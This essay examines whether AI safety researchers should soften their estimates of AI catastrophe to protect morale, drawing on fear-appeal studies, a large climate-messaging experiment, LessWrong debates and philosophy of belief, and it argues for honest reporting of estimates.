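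At first sight this suggests that blunt talk of catastrophe puts recruits off. But the pieces differed in many other ways, including their subject. Readers who discussed the study on LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and that an article with nothing to say about AI risk might have won. The runner-up was a talk by Gates that dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. It scored 5.4 for how much people liked it, against 5.7 for Steinhardt, a gap that chance could easily explain. (The researchers probably knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have helped.)

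Everyone also saw the pieces in the same order, with the authors' names attached. A person can dislike a talk and still think about it for months, and the ratings didn't measure whether a piece had changed anyone's mind or made them more or less willing to work on safety. The study is decent evidence about what machine-learning researchers enjoy reading, but it provides little evidence about morale.

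Gates had more success with conversation. In a separate project, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks, and five or six months later 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The project had no comparison group, and some researchers may have said this to be polite to their interviewer. But evidently at least some researchers can hear about these risks at length without forgetting or dismissing them.

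Field, whose 2025 survey of 111 AI experts came up earlier, ran a proper comparison. He had software assign each expert at random to one of four short readings:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the standard fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that concentrates on other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid and emotional account of the near future
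- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. They were slightly more worried on average afterwards, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario and the WIRED article produced similar responses.

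The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group. With groups this size, a simple comparison of two readings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Answers to Field's statements had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2, so one reading would have had to move people about one point further than another on a five-point scale. Few five-minute readings change professionals' minds that much, though using each person's earlier answers would make the test more sensitive.

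Field also measured beliefs, not motivation. An expert could have finished Aschenbrenner's piece with unchanged views but a much stronger wish to change careers, and the survey wouldn't have detected it. To test the morale argument, someone would need to give groups of researchers the same reasons but different estimates, then check months later what they were working on and how well it was going.

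Field also found that people doing safety work were much more worried about catastrophic risks from AI than people who weren't. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate these risks, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Similarly, the two MIRI researchers who told Bensinger in 2021 that catastrophe was nearly certain were still working there.

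People can therefore be extremely pessimistic and still do the job, but these figures don't show that pessimism helps. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. People may choose safety work because they are worried, or become more worried once they learn the arguments. Anyone who quit out of worry would no longer count as a safety researcher.

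### Fear works better when there is something to do

Psychologists have spent decades studying fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. Most of their experiments concern health, such as smoking or vaccination. One early theory, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes as an inverted U, holds that some fear persuades people, but past a certain point more fear makes the message less effective. This fits the common intuition about p(doom).

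The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a later and more widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, in which people's response to a warning depends on what they think they can do. They first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they consider efficacy, meaning whether an available action would reduce the threat and whether they could carry it out. If they think they can do something useful, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or getting angry with the messenger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, an experiment on messages about heavy drinking, uses the same distinction between danger control and fear control.

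A p(doom) figure describes the threat but not efficacy. Suppose one researcher says, "The risk is 60%, and good work over the next few years could bring it down to 50%." Another says, "The risk is 10%, and nothing you do will change it." Witte's model predicts that the first will do more to get people working, despite the higher estimate. Lowering the 60% to 10% for morale would make the threat look smaller without giving people more reason to think their work matters.

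The testimony fits this too. The researcher Ladish spoke to had heard that every plan would fail, which is a claim about efficacy. Soares's mood improved when he saw new things to try. Estimates of risk and beliefs about efficacy are hard to separate at the extremes, since someone who puts the risk at 99% usually also thinks that little will help. A pessimist who puts it at 60% can much more easily say honestly that effort could matter.

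*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest relevant review, found fairly favourable results for fear appeals. It combined the results of 127 articles that compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014 and involved more than 27,000 people, according to PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015).

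The frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included statements about efficacy had a larger effect. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said of frightening messages in Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say* that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire."

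Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work on average, which is some evidence against the view that frightening people generally makes them give up. But they also found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once, such as getting a vaccination, than for those they have to repeat. Alignment research takes years and involves many failures, so the average from these experiments probably overstates how useful fear is for researchers.

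*Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, was less favourable. It included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people actually did. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations, and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, by 0.71.

Six experiments are not many. The two analyses differ on whether fear helps when people have no useful response, but both find that it helps more when they have one. Most people in the field are already frightened, and the gap between 0.31 and 0.71 suggests that a colleague who knows the danger would gain more from a credible account of what to do than from another reminder of how bad things are.

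Many studies do not measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and people who saw the frightening version were no more likely to get the vaccine.

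Most of these experiments also vary how frightening a message is, while the dispute among safety researchers is partly about a number. People's feelings often change little when a probability changes, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. He cites an experiment in which people would pay only slightly more to avoid a 99% chance of a painful electric shock than a 1% chance. When the threat was losing money, their offers followed the odds much more closely.

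If people react to extinction as they do to the shock, a newcomer who hears "10%" will feel nearly as bad as one who hears "60%". Softening the figure would then sacrifice accuracy and spare them very little distress. The feelings of researchers who work with probabilities may track the number more closely, though it isn't obvious that this carries over to the prospect of their own deaths.

### The climate experiment

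Climate campaigners have had a similar argument about "doom and gloom" for years, and a large experiment has tested the effect of such messages. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention used gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change to produce negative emotions.

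Participants then answered questions about their climate beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, they could choose to do a tedious task, searching screens of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a participant completed, up to eight, the team paid to have a tree planted.

The gloomy messages increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who saw them did less of the tree-planting task than the control group. The messages also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

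This is probably the best experimental evidence for the morale argument. It would mean that a pessimist can get a lot of attention while reducing the amount of hard work people do, and that the attention might make that drop harder to notice. Upvoting "Death With Dignity" took about as much effort as sharing a post. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that making the consequences of climate change more vivid may have made individual efforts such as planting trees seem futile, as Witte's model would predict when the threat is large and the remedy small.

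However, the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience before they reached the final task. When the team adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions now appeared to increase planting, so time explains at least part of the pattern.

People also planted fewer trees after writing a letter to a member of a future generation, and after reading an appeal to work together. Both are close to what someone might recommend as a hopeful alternative to a bleak account of disaster. The letter even produced the largest increase in policy support. Since all three reduced effort, despair can't fully explain the drop.

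People seem to be bad at predicting what will motivate others. In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for participants in the United States. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a more recent contest between interventions, likewise found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental organisations promote it. Confident claims that candour will paralyse or galvanise people deserve some suspicion if they rest only on how the speaker would react.

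### Why safety researchers may react differently

Participants in the climate experiment could doubt that one more tree mattered, but each page they completed did produce a tree. A safety researcher may spend two years on a project without knowing whether it could ever help. Safety researchers depend more on other people's judgement of which efforts are promising, so a respected colleague who calls their plan hopeless could hurt their motivation much more than a gloomy message from a stranger.

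Researchers have reasons to keep going that survey participants lack. They have salaries, colleagues and reputations, and many enjoy the technical problems. These reasons make researchers who lose hope less likely to stop working suddenly, but could also hide a slow loss of effort, since a discouraged person can stay in a job for years while doing the minimum.

Exposure also differs. The climate interventions were supposed to take five minutes at most, and participants went straight from them to the outcome questions. Safety researchers hear high estimates for years, often from friends. They might get used to the estimates, as people do with other bad news, or the effect might build up. Bourgon's description of MIRI suggests that it builds up, but MIRI's research failures were accumulating at the same time.

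Newcomers are probably closer to the people in these experiments, because they are still deciding whether to get involved and many are sceptical. The drop in policy support among people with weaker climate beliefs is a reason to be careful with newcomers. Established researchers have already heard the bleakest estimates and stayed in the field, so they are likely to be less easily discouraged than average. A researcher who truthfully says that bleak estimates never bothered them may still be a bad guide to how a student will react.

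## Can people face bad odds and stay motivated?

People who accept a bleak forecast can try to change how they feel about it instead of changing the forecast. Yudkowsky's talk of "dignity" was one attempt to help them do this, and his readers soon proposed others. If any of these approaches works, researchers can protect their morale without softening their forecasts.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish took the idea behind *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far enough behind will nearly always lose by only limiting the damage each turn. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, which players call "outs", and plan for drawing one. If a player has one draw left and only one of the 40 cards in the deck would help, planning for that card wins one game in 40, while playing safe wins none. So a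 player can know the chance is only 2.5% and still know what to do.

Ladish thought his strategy and Yudkowsky's differed only in their connotations. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. That made him picture someone peaceful who had stopped fighting, whereas a Magic player looking for outs stays careful and engaged until the game is over. He also disliked Yudkowsky's advice not to get one's hopes up. Thinking about a glorious future helped him get out of bed, and he thought people could stay hopeful while facing long odds. He was very confident that "dignity" was the wrong frame for him, but not that "outs" would suit people in general.

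The main objection was that people trying to save the world, unlike Magic players, can't list all their outs. Someone who plays for the outs they have thought of may ruin others they haven't noticed. A reckless scheme to delay AI can look sensible to someone who assumes, perhaps without realising it, that nobody will find a better way. One commenter wanted anyone who adopted the phrase to first imagine somebody screaming at them that they will never know all their outs.

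Ladish wrote in the post that most crazy or violent plans are dumb and unlikely to work, so playing to your outs doesn't justify them. In the comments he said he worried less about people making dangerous plans than about people not trying to make good ones. A commenter replied that doing huge damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few misguided readers could outweigh the good the post did. Ladish agreed that this was a real concern, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This isn't very reassuring, since Aum's incompetent attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

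Ladish also distinguished playing to your outs from wishful thinking. He argued that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that a person can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the rest will happen. Suppose humanity survives only if AI companies slow down and researchers learn to detect deceptive AI systems. A researcher can work on detection while thinking a slowdown unlikely. But if they start telling people that a slowdown is coming, because otherwise their work would be pointless, they have slipped into wishful thinking.

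In the comments, Ladish admitted that he didn't currently know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping someone would find one. The card-game analogy gives little guidance in that situation. One reader argued that if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game, people should drop the phrase "playing to your outs". Another expected that a hundred people all playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes.

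*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, an April 2025 review of essays on living with a bleak forecast, raises a related worry about relying on a chain of unlikely events. A player of the card game Magic might count on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% chance, which gives a 3% chance of winning. The reviewer fears that this habit pushes people towards complete plans for saving the world, which nobody can make robust. Better tools for understanding AI systems, or talking to governments, would leave humanity better off without being complete plans.

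These objections seem like good reasons not to choose projects by asking which one wins the game. One of Ladish's commenters preferred to ask which plan was more dignified, and compared this to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. But the objections don't make Ladish's attitude dishonest. He offers it to people who accept Yudkowsky's forecast, and they can adopt it without believing the odds are any better.

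### Hope without a higher estimate

A person who says "there's hope" may mean that the odds are decent, or that they want a good outcome, think it's possible and intend to work for it. In the second sense, hope is an attitude towards the facts rather than a forecast, so people who agree on every probability can still differ in how hopeful they are.

The two meanings are easy to confuse, however. One researcher who wrote a hopeful essay about AI later explained that being hopeful is not a claim about the facts, and said that a 95% chance of human extinction within their lifetime was credible. They also found a p(doom) of about 10% less believable than one of about 90%. They gave these figures after a reader asked for a list of truths they had left out because they didn't further hope. The researcher denied having written the essay that way. Even so, someone who read only the hopeful points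 could have come away with a far lower estimate of the risk than the researcher's. A hopeful tone is much less likely to mislead if the speaker also gives their estimate.

Other writers on LessWrong advise letting one's mood differ from one's forecast. Some call the link between the two a "grim-o-meter", which makes a person feel as bad as the world's prospects are. Ladish had disconnected his because it wasn't helping him. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, by a writer who is fairly optimistic about AI, says its writer never had much of a link and probably wouldn't panic even about an asteroid certain to kill everyone. The writer admits that this makes their thinking a bit reckless, and is grateful that other people do get alarmed. A calm person may need some other reminder to check whether a plan is dangerous.

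*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by the person who wrote the 2025 review, advises people to let themselves feel bad. The writer had recently become a parent and thought the chance of things going well might be 3% or 5%. They refuse to believe anything more comforting than the evidence supports, or to distract themselves so much that they might as well not know the odds. They make room for grief alongside good meals, music and time with their daughter. This approach draws partly on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to tolerate painful feelings and still act on their values, including by trying to change the situation that causes those feelings.

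The guide allows people to cheer themselves up by improving the world, correcting a false belief or remembering the good things alongside the bad, but not by deceiving themselves. That rule is a useful test for the other proposals. Ladish's daydreams about a glorious future pass it as long as they don't change his view of the odds.

Calm can also be the more accurate response. The 2025 review quotes an essayist called Valentine, who argues that if your body is reacting as though you must act within minutes to survive, and you don't, "you are not perceiving reality accurately." A researcher who thinks disaster is likely within ten years can still be wrong to feel in immediate physical danger.

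Seeking comfort can also make people more pessimistic. The guide's writer feels some pressure to raise their p(doom), because being sure of the worst can be easier than living with uncertainty, and because someone with no hope suffers less from bad news. They also think that depression makes every prediction more pessimistic, and that predicting doom can make people depressed. So a researcher who puts p(doom) at 99% may be managing their feelings as much as one who puts it at 10%, and both should check whether they would give the same number in a different mood.

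How many people can do any of this is unclear. The reviewer doubts that many can give something very low odds and stay motivated to pursue it. They suspect that people who say they are playing to their outs have quietly switched to the goal of playing as well as possible, which they consider "dignity points by another name". The reviewer had found something similar useful in private life. When their wife had cancer, they did many things so that, if she died, they wouldn't think of something they could have tried and hadn't. (She recovered.)

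At least a few people stay motivated despite bad odds, including the two most pessimistic MIRI researchers in Bensinger's survey. But the advice in these essays comes mostly from what worked for the writer, and people who found that nothing worked are less likely to publish a guide.

### Asking readers to do something

Pessimists can also help readers' morale by changing what they include alongside the forecast. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user tcelferact complained that posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were extremely tough emotionally and led them to use the forum less. tcelferact suspected that some people who write about AI risk, like some climate reporters, were unconsciously relieving their own anxiety by making others anxious.

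tcelferact didn't want anyone to hold back a realistic assessment. They asked writers to consider what action they wanted readers to take, and to have a good answer. Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* magazine passed this test because it was harrowing but clearly called for support for certain political measures. This is close to what the research on fear appeals recommends.

Some people replied that knowing the truth matters more than the forum's mood when the two conflict. Someone else proposed tags that would let overwhelmed users hide pessimistic posts. tcelferact thought something was wrong with filtering out only the bad news, and worried about missing important information.

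The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that writers aim for anger and moral outrage, which he thought bring people together against a threat. He thought despair and resignation make people wait passively for disaster. He acknowledged that outrage also encourages tribalism and violence and makes it harder to think objectively. tcelferact was happy for people to express outrage as long as they also said what they were doing and what they wanted readers to do.

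It is reasonable for researchers to make a habit of suggesting an action when they report bad news, but requiring it would be harmful. A researcher who discovers that a popular safety technique doesn't work should publish the result even if they have no replacement. If they had to supply an action first, they might wait too long or recommend something they didn't believe in. They could say, "I don't know what to do about this, and I'd like help finding out," which is also a request for action.

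### Do people act only between 5% and 95%?

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, which appeared about three weeks after "Death With Dignity", argues that people are tired of hearing about crises and will take on a new one only if it is plausible, serious and avoidable. It says pessimists should therefore "give them the impression" that the chance of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do. Otherwise, it claims, people have no reason to act and might as well turn to another crisis or enjoy the time they have left.

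But the case for acting depends on how much difference the action makes:

reduction in risk = chance of doom without action − chance of doom with action

| Risk without action | Risk with action | Reduction | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 points | Yes |
| 10% | 9% | 1 point | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | None | Yes |
| 99% | 96% | 3 points | No |
| 4% | 1% | 3 points | No |

If the actions take the same effort, cutting the chance of doom from 95% to 90% is worth five times as much as cutting it from 10% to 9%, even though the first situation sounds nearly hopeless and the second manageable. The 50% row meets both conditions although acting achieves nothing. A commenter gave a real estimate of this kind when the post's writer asked for one, putting the chance of avoiding doom at 15% "action or no action" because they couldn't see who would act or how. That makes the chance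 of doom 85% either way, which is well within both limits but gives no reason to act.

The post's ending conflicts with its thresholds. It says that raising the chance of a wonderful future by a fraction of a percent would be worth trillions of lives in expectation, and that there is "no better deal than that". By that reasoning, people should be eager to reduce the risk from 99% to 98.5%.

"Action" here also means everyone's combined efforts, while each reader has to decide alone what to do. Suppose 1,000 people, contributing equally, could reduce the risk of extinction from 95% to 90%. Each person would then reduce it by 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000. With eight billion people alive, that is 400,000 lives saved on average. Someone who understands this arithmetic may still lack motivation because they feel that their work won't change anything.

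One commenter objected that the post treats action as a single thing, when people need to know which action to take. They argued that pessimism about a particular approach can help, because a researcher who learns that their project is useless can move to a better one. They acknowledged that a pessimist might be overconfident, cause people to abandon an idea that was wrong but useful, or discourage a few people into quitting. They also thought the right response depends on how hard the problem is. Trying many approaches at once may work if the problem is five times harder than people hope, but if it is 100,000 times harder, people will eventually have to discard nearly all of them and concentrate on the few that could succeed.

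The thresholds might still describe how the public behaves, since many people probably ignore dangers that seem very unlikely or impossible to prevent. But the post gives no evidence that interest starts at 5% or disappears at 95%, and probability neglect makes such sharp limits unlikely.

The post's advice about what impression to give is harmless for some speakers. Someone who believes action would bring the risk down to 80% shouldn't talk as if disaster were certain, and the post is right to ask pessimists not to inflate their views. But it also asks them to be truthful, and a researcher who puts the risk at 98% without action and 97% with it can give the recommended impression only by softening their view. Someone who puts the risk at 3% without action would have to exaggerate. The writer admits being unsure what to say to people above 95%.

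A researcher this pessimistic can honestly say, "I think we'll probably all die whatever we do. But this work might take the risk from 98% to 97%, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone is worth a career." If they are unsure whether the work would lower the risk to 90% or 97%, they can say that too, but giving only the 90% because it sounds better would be softening.

According to the post, pessimists should also avoid casting doubt on solutions such as regulation merely because they expect them to fail, and should discuss a path that both people find plausible. This is sensible in a conversation, but it becomes misleading if the other person is about to spend years working on regulation and wrongly thinks the pessimist expects it to work.

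### When is it reasonable to be slow to lose confidence?

Ladish and the others change how people feel about the estimate without changing the estimate itself. Some philosophers go further and argue that a person's goals can sometimes affect what they should believe.

The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford rejected this. *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*, a university guide to his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief", introduces his story of a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who drown. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his confidence. *Philosophy 1600*, a set of seminar notes, quotes Clifford's conclusion that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

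By Clifford's rule, a researcher who talks themselves down from a 60% chance of doom to 10% to stay cheerful has done wrong, even if humanity survives. So has one who declares doom certain without the evidence to support it. But the rule still allows people to work on a problem when they think the odds are terrible.

In *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James thought people could follow their hopes when the evidence can't settle what he called a genuine option. This is an unavoidable, important choice between two beliefs that both seem possible to the person. He also pointed out that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". In his example, a few bandits rob a whole train because each passenger expects to fight alone. If the passengers believed that everyone would rise together, they would, and nobody would attempt the robbery.

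Critch's warning that gloom about cooperation between AI companies can be self-fulfilling relies on the same idea. But believing that an AI system is safe does not help make it safe. James's argument also works better for a yes-or-no belief than for an estimate. A researcher has to decide whether to work on a problem, but they can choose to work on it while estimating a 10% chance of success, so they don't have to believe they will succeed.

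In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) offer a more modest defence of optimism. They observe that people often give up on difficult goals because they lose confidence, even when they have the willpower to continue. They define an evidential threshold as how much evidence a person needs before revising a belief. Evidence about a distant goal seldom supports only one conclusion, so reasonable people can have different thresholds. Morton and Paul argue that someone who has committed to a goal has good reason to raise their threshold, because even a brief loss of confidence could make them quit.

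A student who hasn't chosen a subject might reasonably drop English after one disastrous grade. Once they have committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make them leave, but they still have to take the result seriously, study differently and keep track of further failures. If the failures continue, at some point they should sharply lower their estimate of success, though an impartial observer has no comparable reason to wait before lowering theirs.

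This could justify an alignment researcher in staying fairly confident about a project after a failed experiment, but it wouldn't justify someone who already thinks doom is 98% likely in lowering that estimate to 80% for morale. Morton and Paul say that commitment doesn't change the meaning of evidence a person already has. An adult who has often tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes isn't entitled to optimism just because they resolve to become a world-class runner.

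Morton and Paul also think people should be quicker to lose confidence when failure would be ruinous. A poor student who persists with a course and fails it could lose their funding and have to leave college. With advanced AI, failure may also harm people other than the person persisting. If the managers of an AI company have committed themselves to building it safely, a high threshold for losing confidence would let them stay confident through several warning signs, at everyone else's risk. This makes them much more like Clifford's shipowner, who risked his passengers' lives, than like the physics student.

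*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul have trouble reconciling how a person should reason before committing with how they should reason afterwards. A newcomer might reject a research project because of one bad result, but if they had joined a month earlier, they might have shrugged off the same result. It is hard to see how they could explain the difference to themselves without admitting that one response was less accurate.

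Morton and Paul are more sceptical of hope that people keep separate from their beliefs, which they call keeping "two sets of books". They think it sounds almost contradictory to be hopeful of success while believing there is very little hope. Acting on such hope when failure is costly is like climbing a ladder you think is broken. But they accept that hope makes more sense for people without good alternatives, such as prisoners and the seriously ill. Someone who wants humanity to survive is in much the same position, because no other goal can replace that one. But that person can choose among research projects, so hope is a poor reason to stay with one that probably won't work.

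None of these philosophers permits a researcher to tell others something the researcher doesn't believe. Suppose a safety technique fails a test. An outsider lowers its chance of eventual success from 30% to 15%, while the researcher who invented it stays at 30%. Clifford would allow staying at 30% only if the evidence still supported that number. Morton and Paul would allow it if 30% was still a reasonable reading of the evidence, and James might too if the researcher's confidence could help the technique succeed.

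A funder deciding whether to pay for the project or a student deciding whether to join has no commitment to protect. The researcher could tell them, "I still think it's 30%, but I've put three years into this, and someone who hadn't would probably say 15%."

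## Does optimism for morale corrupt shared beliefs?

A researcher who gives a more hopeful estimate than they believe may cheer up a colleague, but the colleague may also plan around that estimate and repeat it to others. Critics of optimism for morale think it leads a group to fool itself about its plans, lose track of what its members believe and work on the wrong things. Others think the field has the opposite problem, that people pick up extreme pessimism from those they admire.

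### Planning for a world that probably won't happen

Yudkowsky warned in "Death With Dignity" that people who allow themselves one convenient assumption seldom stop there. Imagine a researcher whose plan needs the leading AI companies to agree to a long pause, a present-day safety technique to keep working on far more capable systems, and governments to catch anyone who cheats. If each of these has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all three is

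0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

A project that needed only the safety technique to work would have a 20% chance of paying off. To be as valuable, the plan with three assumptions would have to do 25 times as much good when it worked. Researchers can make that comparison if they keep track of their assumptions, but not if they have come to treat them as facts, because then they expect the plan to work.

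But the 0.8% figure assumes that the plan's steps are independent. Companies that agreed to a pause might also help governments enforce it. If a pause raised the chance of enforcement from 20% to 60%, the plan's chance of success would triple to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 2.4%. Treating probabilities that tend to rise together as independent can make a reasonable plan look hopeless.

Any plan for a hard problem also has to assume that some things go right. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish separated "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to happen if humanity is to survive at all. This distinction matters when researchers choose between plans. If everyone dies without a pause no matter what researchers do, they can assume there will be one, because their choice of plan makes no difference otherwise. But if some plan would help even without a pause, assuming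 one can lead them to the wrong choice.

| Plan | Success with a pause | Success without one | Overall, if a pause is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare experiments to run during a pause | 30% | 0% | 6% |
| Improve the safety tests that companies already use | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Someone who assumes the pause will happen will prepare the experiments, because 30% is better than 10%, but that choice lowers the overall chance of success by four percentage points. So before relying on an assumption, researchers should ask whether they could do something else that would help if the assumption is false.

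One of Ladish's readers pointed out that humanity might survive because the next few years go less badly than expected. In that case, someone who had staked everything on one long shot would usually do worse than someone who had taken ordinary, sensible steps.

Planning around an assumption is also different from believing it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* argues that adopting an unlikely belief for the sake of hope will distort a person's other beliefs, because people infer some beliefs from others. A researcher who has talked themselves into thinking a safety technique will work may decide that a test it fails was unfair, and then trust the people who designed the test less. According to the post, changing one's goal, as Yudkowsky did with "dignity", is safer but can also lead people to the wrong action. This all seems plausible, but the post gives no examples of it happening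 to AI researchers.

### How a false 20% becomes a newcomer's 26%

When a researcher misleads colleagues, the error can spread to people the researcher never meets. Take a team of four who all believe the risk of catastrophe is 60% but say 20% to keep spirits up. Ana joins the team. Her own reading has led her to 50%, but her colleagues know much more than she does, so she gives their view a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2:

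- what she concludes from the softened figure: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%
- what she would have concluded from the real one: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%

Ana is sensible to give weight to people who know more, but the more modest she is about her own judgment, the further the false figure shifts her view.

Next month Leo joins, also with an estimate of 50%. He asks all five people and hears 20% four times and 26% once, for an average of 21.2%. Using the same weights as Ana, he gets 27%. Most of Ana's 26% came from the other four, so Leo has counted their false figure again. The five answers also give him a misleading impression of agreement, since they are all within six points of each other. If Ana had told him 50%, he would have noticed that someone disagreed and could have asked why.

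| What the four colleagues say | What Ana says | What Leo concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26%, after adjusting for their view | 27.0% |
| 20% | 50%, from her own reasoning | 30.8% |
| 60% | 58%, after adjusting for their view | 57.7% |
| 60% | 50%, from her own reasoning | 56.4% |

Ana's choice of which figure to report shifts Leo's estimate by less than four points, while her colleagues' choice to soften theirs shifts it by more than 25. Careful reporting by newcomers can reduce double counting, but it can't do much to correct a false figure from the people everyone listens to.

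### Two estimates from the same person

Ana's 50% is her independent impression, which is what she would estimate from her own reasoning before adjusting for other people's views. Her 26% is her all-things-considered estimate, which includes that adjustment. Her independent impression can draw on her colleagues' arguments, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea seems to have started with Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others."

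People can double count opinions without being dishonest. *EA Concepts* gives the example of two friends, Aaron and Max, who each forecast rain by averaging their own view with whatever the other says. The figures imply that Aaron starts at 60% and Max at 80%. Aaron speaks first, so Max averages the two and reaches 70%. Max then tells Aaron 70%, and Aaron averages that with his own 60% to get 65%. Both have followed the same rule, but Aaron has counted his own opinion twice. If Max had told him 80%, both would have ended at 70%.

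People who accept this distinction usually recommend discussing independent impressions but acting on all-things-considered estimates. Some would act on independent impressions too, at least when choosing research. If everyone adjusts towards the same average, they may all prepare for the most likely scenario and leave the others uncovered. Researchers who follow their own judgement cover more scenarios as a group, though some will spend years on ideas that better-informed people could have told them were wrong.

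In practice, people find it hard to separate their own views from those of others. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post about when advanced AI will arrive, said they usually give probabilities fairly close to their own view "to avoid deference cascades", in which people adopt a view from others who adopted it from someone else. But they had formed that view by talking to many people and couldn't fully remove those people's influence.

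*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests an easier step, which is for people who haven't worked out their own forecast to say whose they are using. It suggests doing the same for p(doom). Ana could say, "I'd have guessed 50%, but the team says 20% and they know more than I do, so I'm at 26%." Leo would then know he was hearing the team's figure again, and her colleagues might feel uncomfortable enough to correct it.

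### When everyone hides the same opinion

Ana's colleagues all know that they are softening. In a stranger case, each member of a group hides a grim view and takes the others' cheerfulness as sincere. The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification", and he has applied the same analysis to what people claim to know or believe. His best-known case is Eastern Europe before 1989, where many people who disliked their Communist governments supported them in public. Each underestimated how many others felt the same way, and the speed of the governments' collapse surprised almost everyone.

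The theory explains how a group's public opinion can change suddenly while private opinion stays the same. Imagine five researchers who all privately put the risk at 60%. Two will say so once one other person has. The other three are more cautious and will wait for two, three and four others respectively. Nobody goes first, so the group sounds calm indefinitely. If one of the two bolder researchers speaks without waiting, the other follows, and then the three cautious ones do too. An outsider would probably conclude that some recent event had alarmed them.

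The citizens Kuran describes hid their views mainly to protect themselves, while someone who softens their views for morale wants to protect others. Both mislead listeners, but silence meant to protect others should be easier to end. If all five researchers already believe 60%, none of them has anyone to protect, and they would find that out by comparing anonymous estimates.

MIRI claimed in 2024 that something like this happens in AI safety. It wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public a "watered-down version of the message". MIRI is well placed to hear such things, but it gave no names or numbers, and it was explaining why the world needed an organisation as blunt as itself. These people may have agreed that the danger was serious without sharing MIRI's near-certainty, in which case their milder public statements could have accurately reflected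 their views.

### Guarding a reputation and managing an image

Some people think that constantly adjusting one's speech also harms one's own thinking. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, made a version of this argument in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021). In her terms, people who guard their reputation or honour have fixed standards and want others to know that they keep them, like the Lannisters in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. People who manage PR instead try to predict which words will upset others and avoid those words. Salamon thinks this makes people afraid of imagined dangers and gradually stops them from communicating anything at all.

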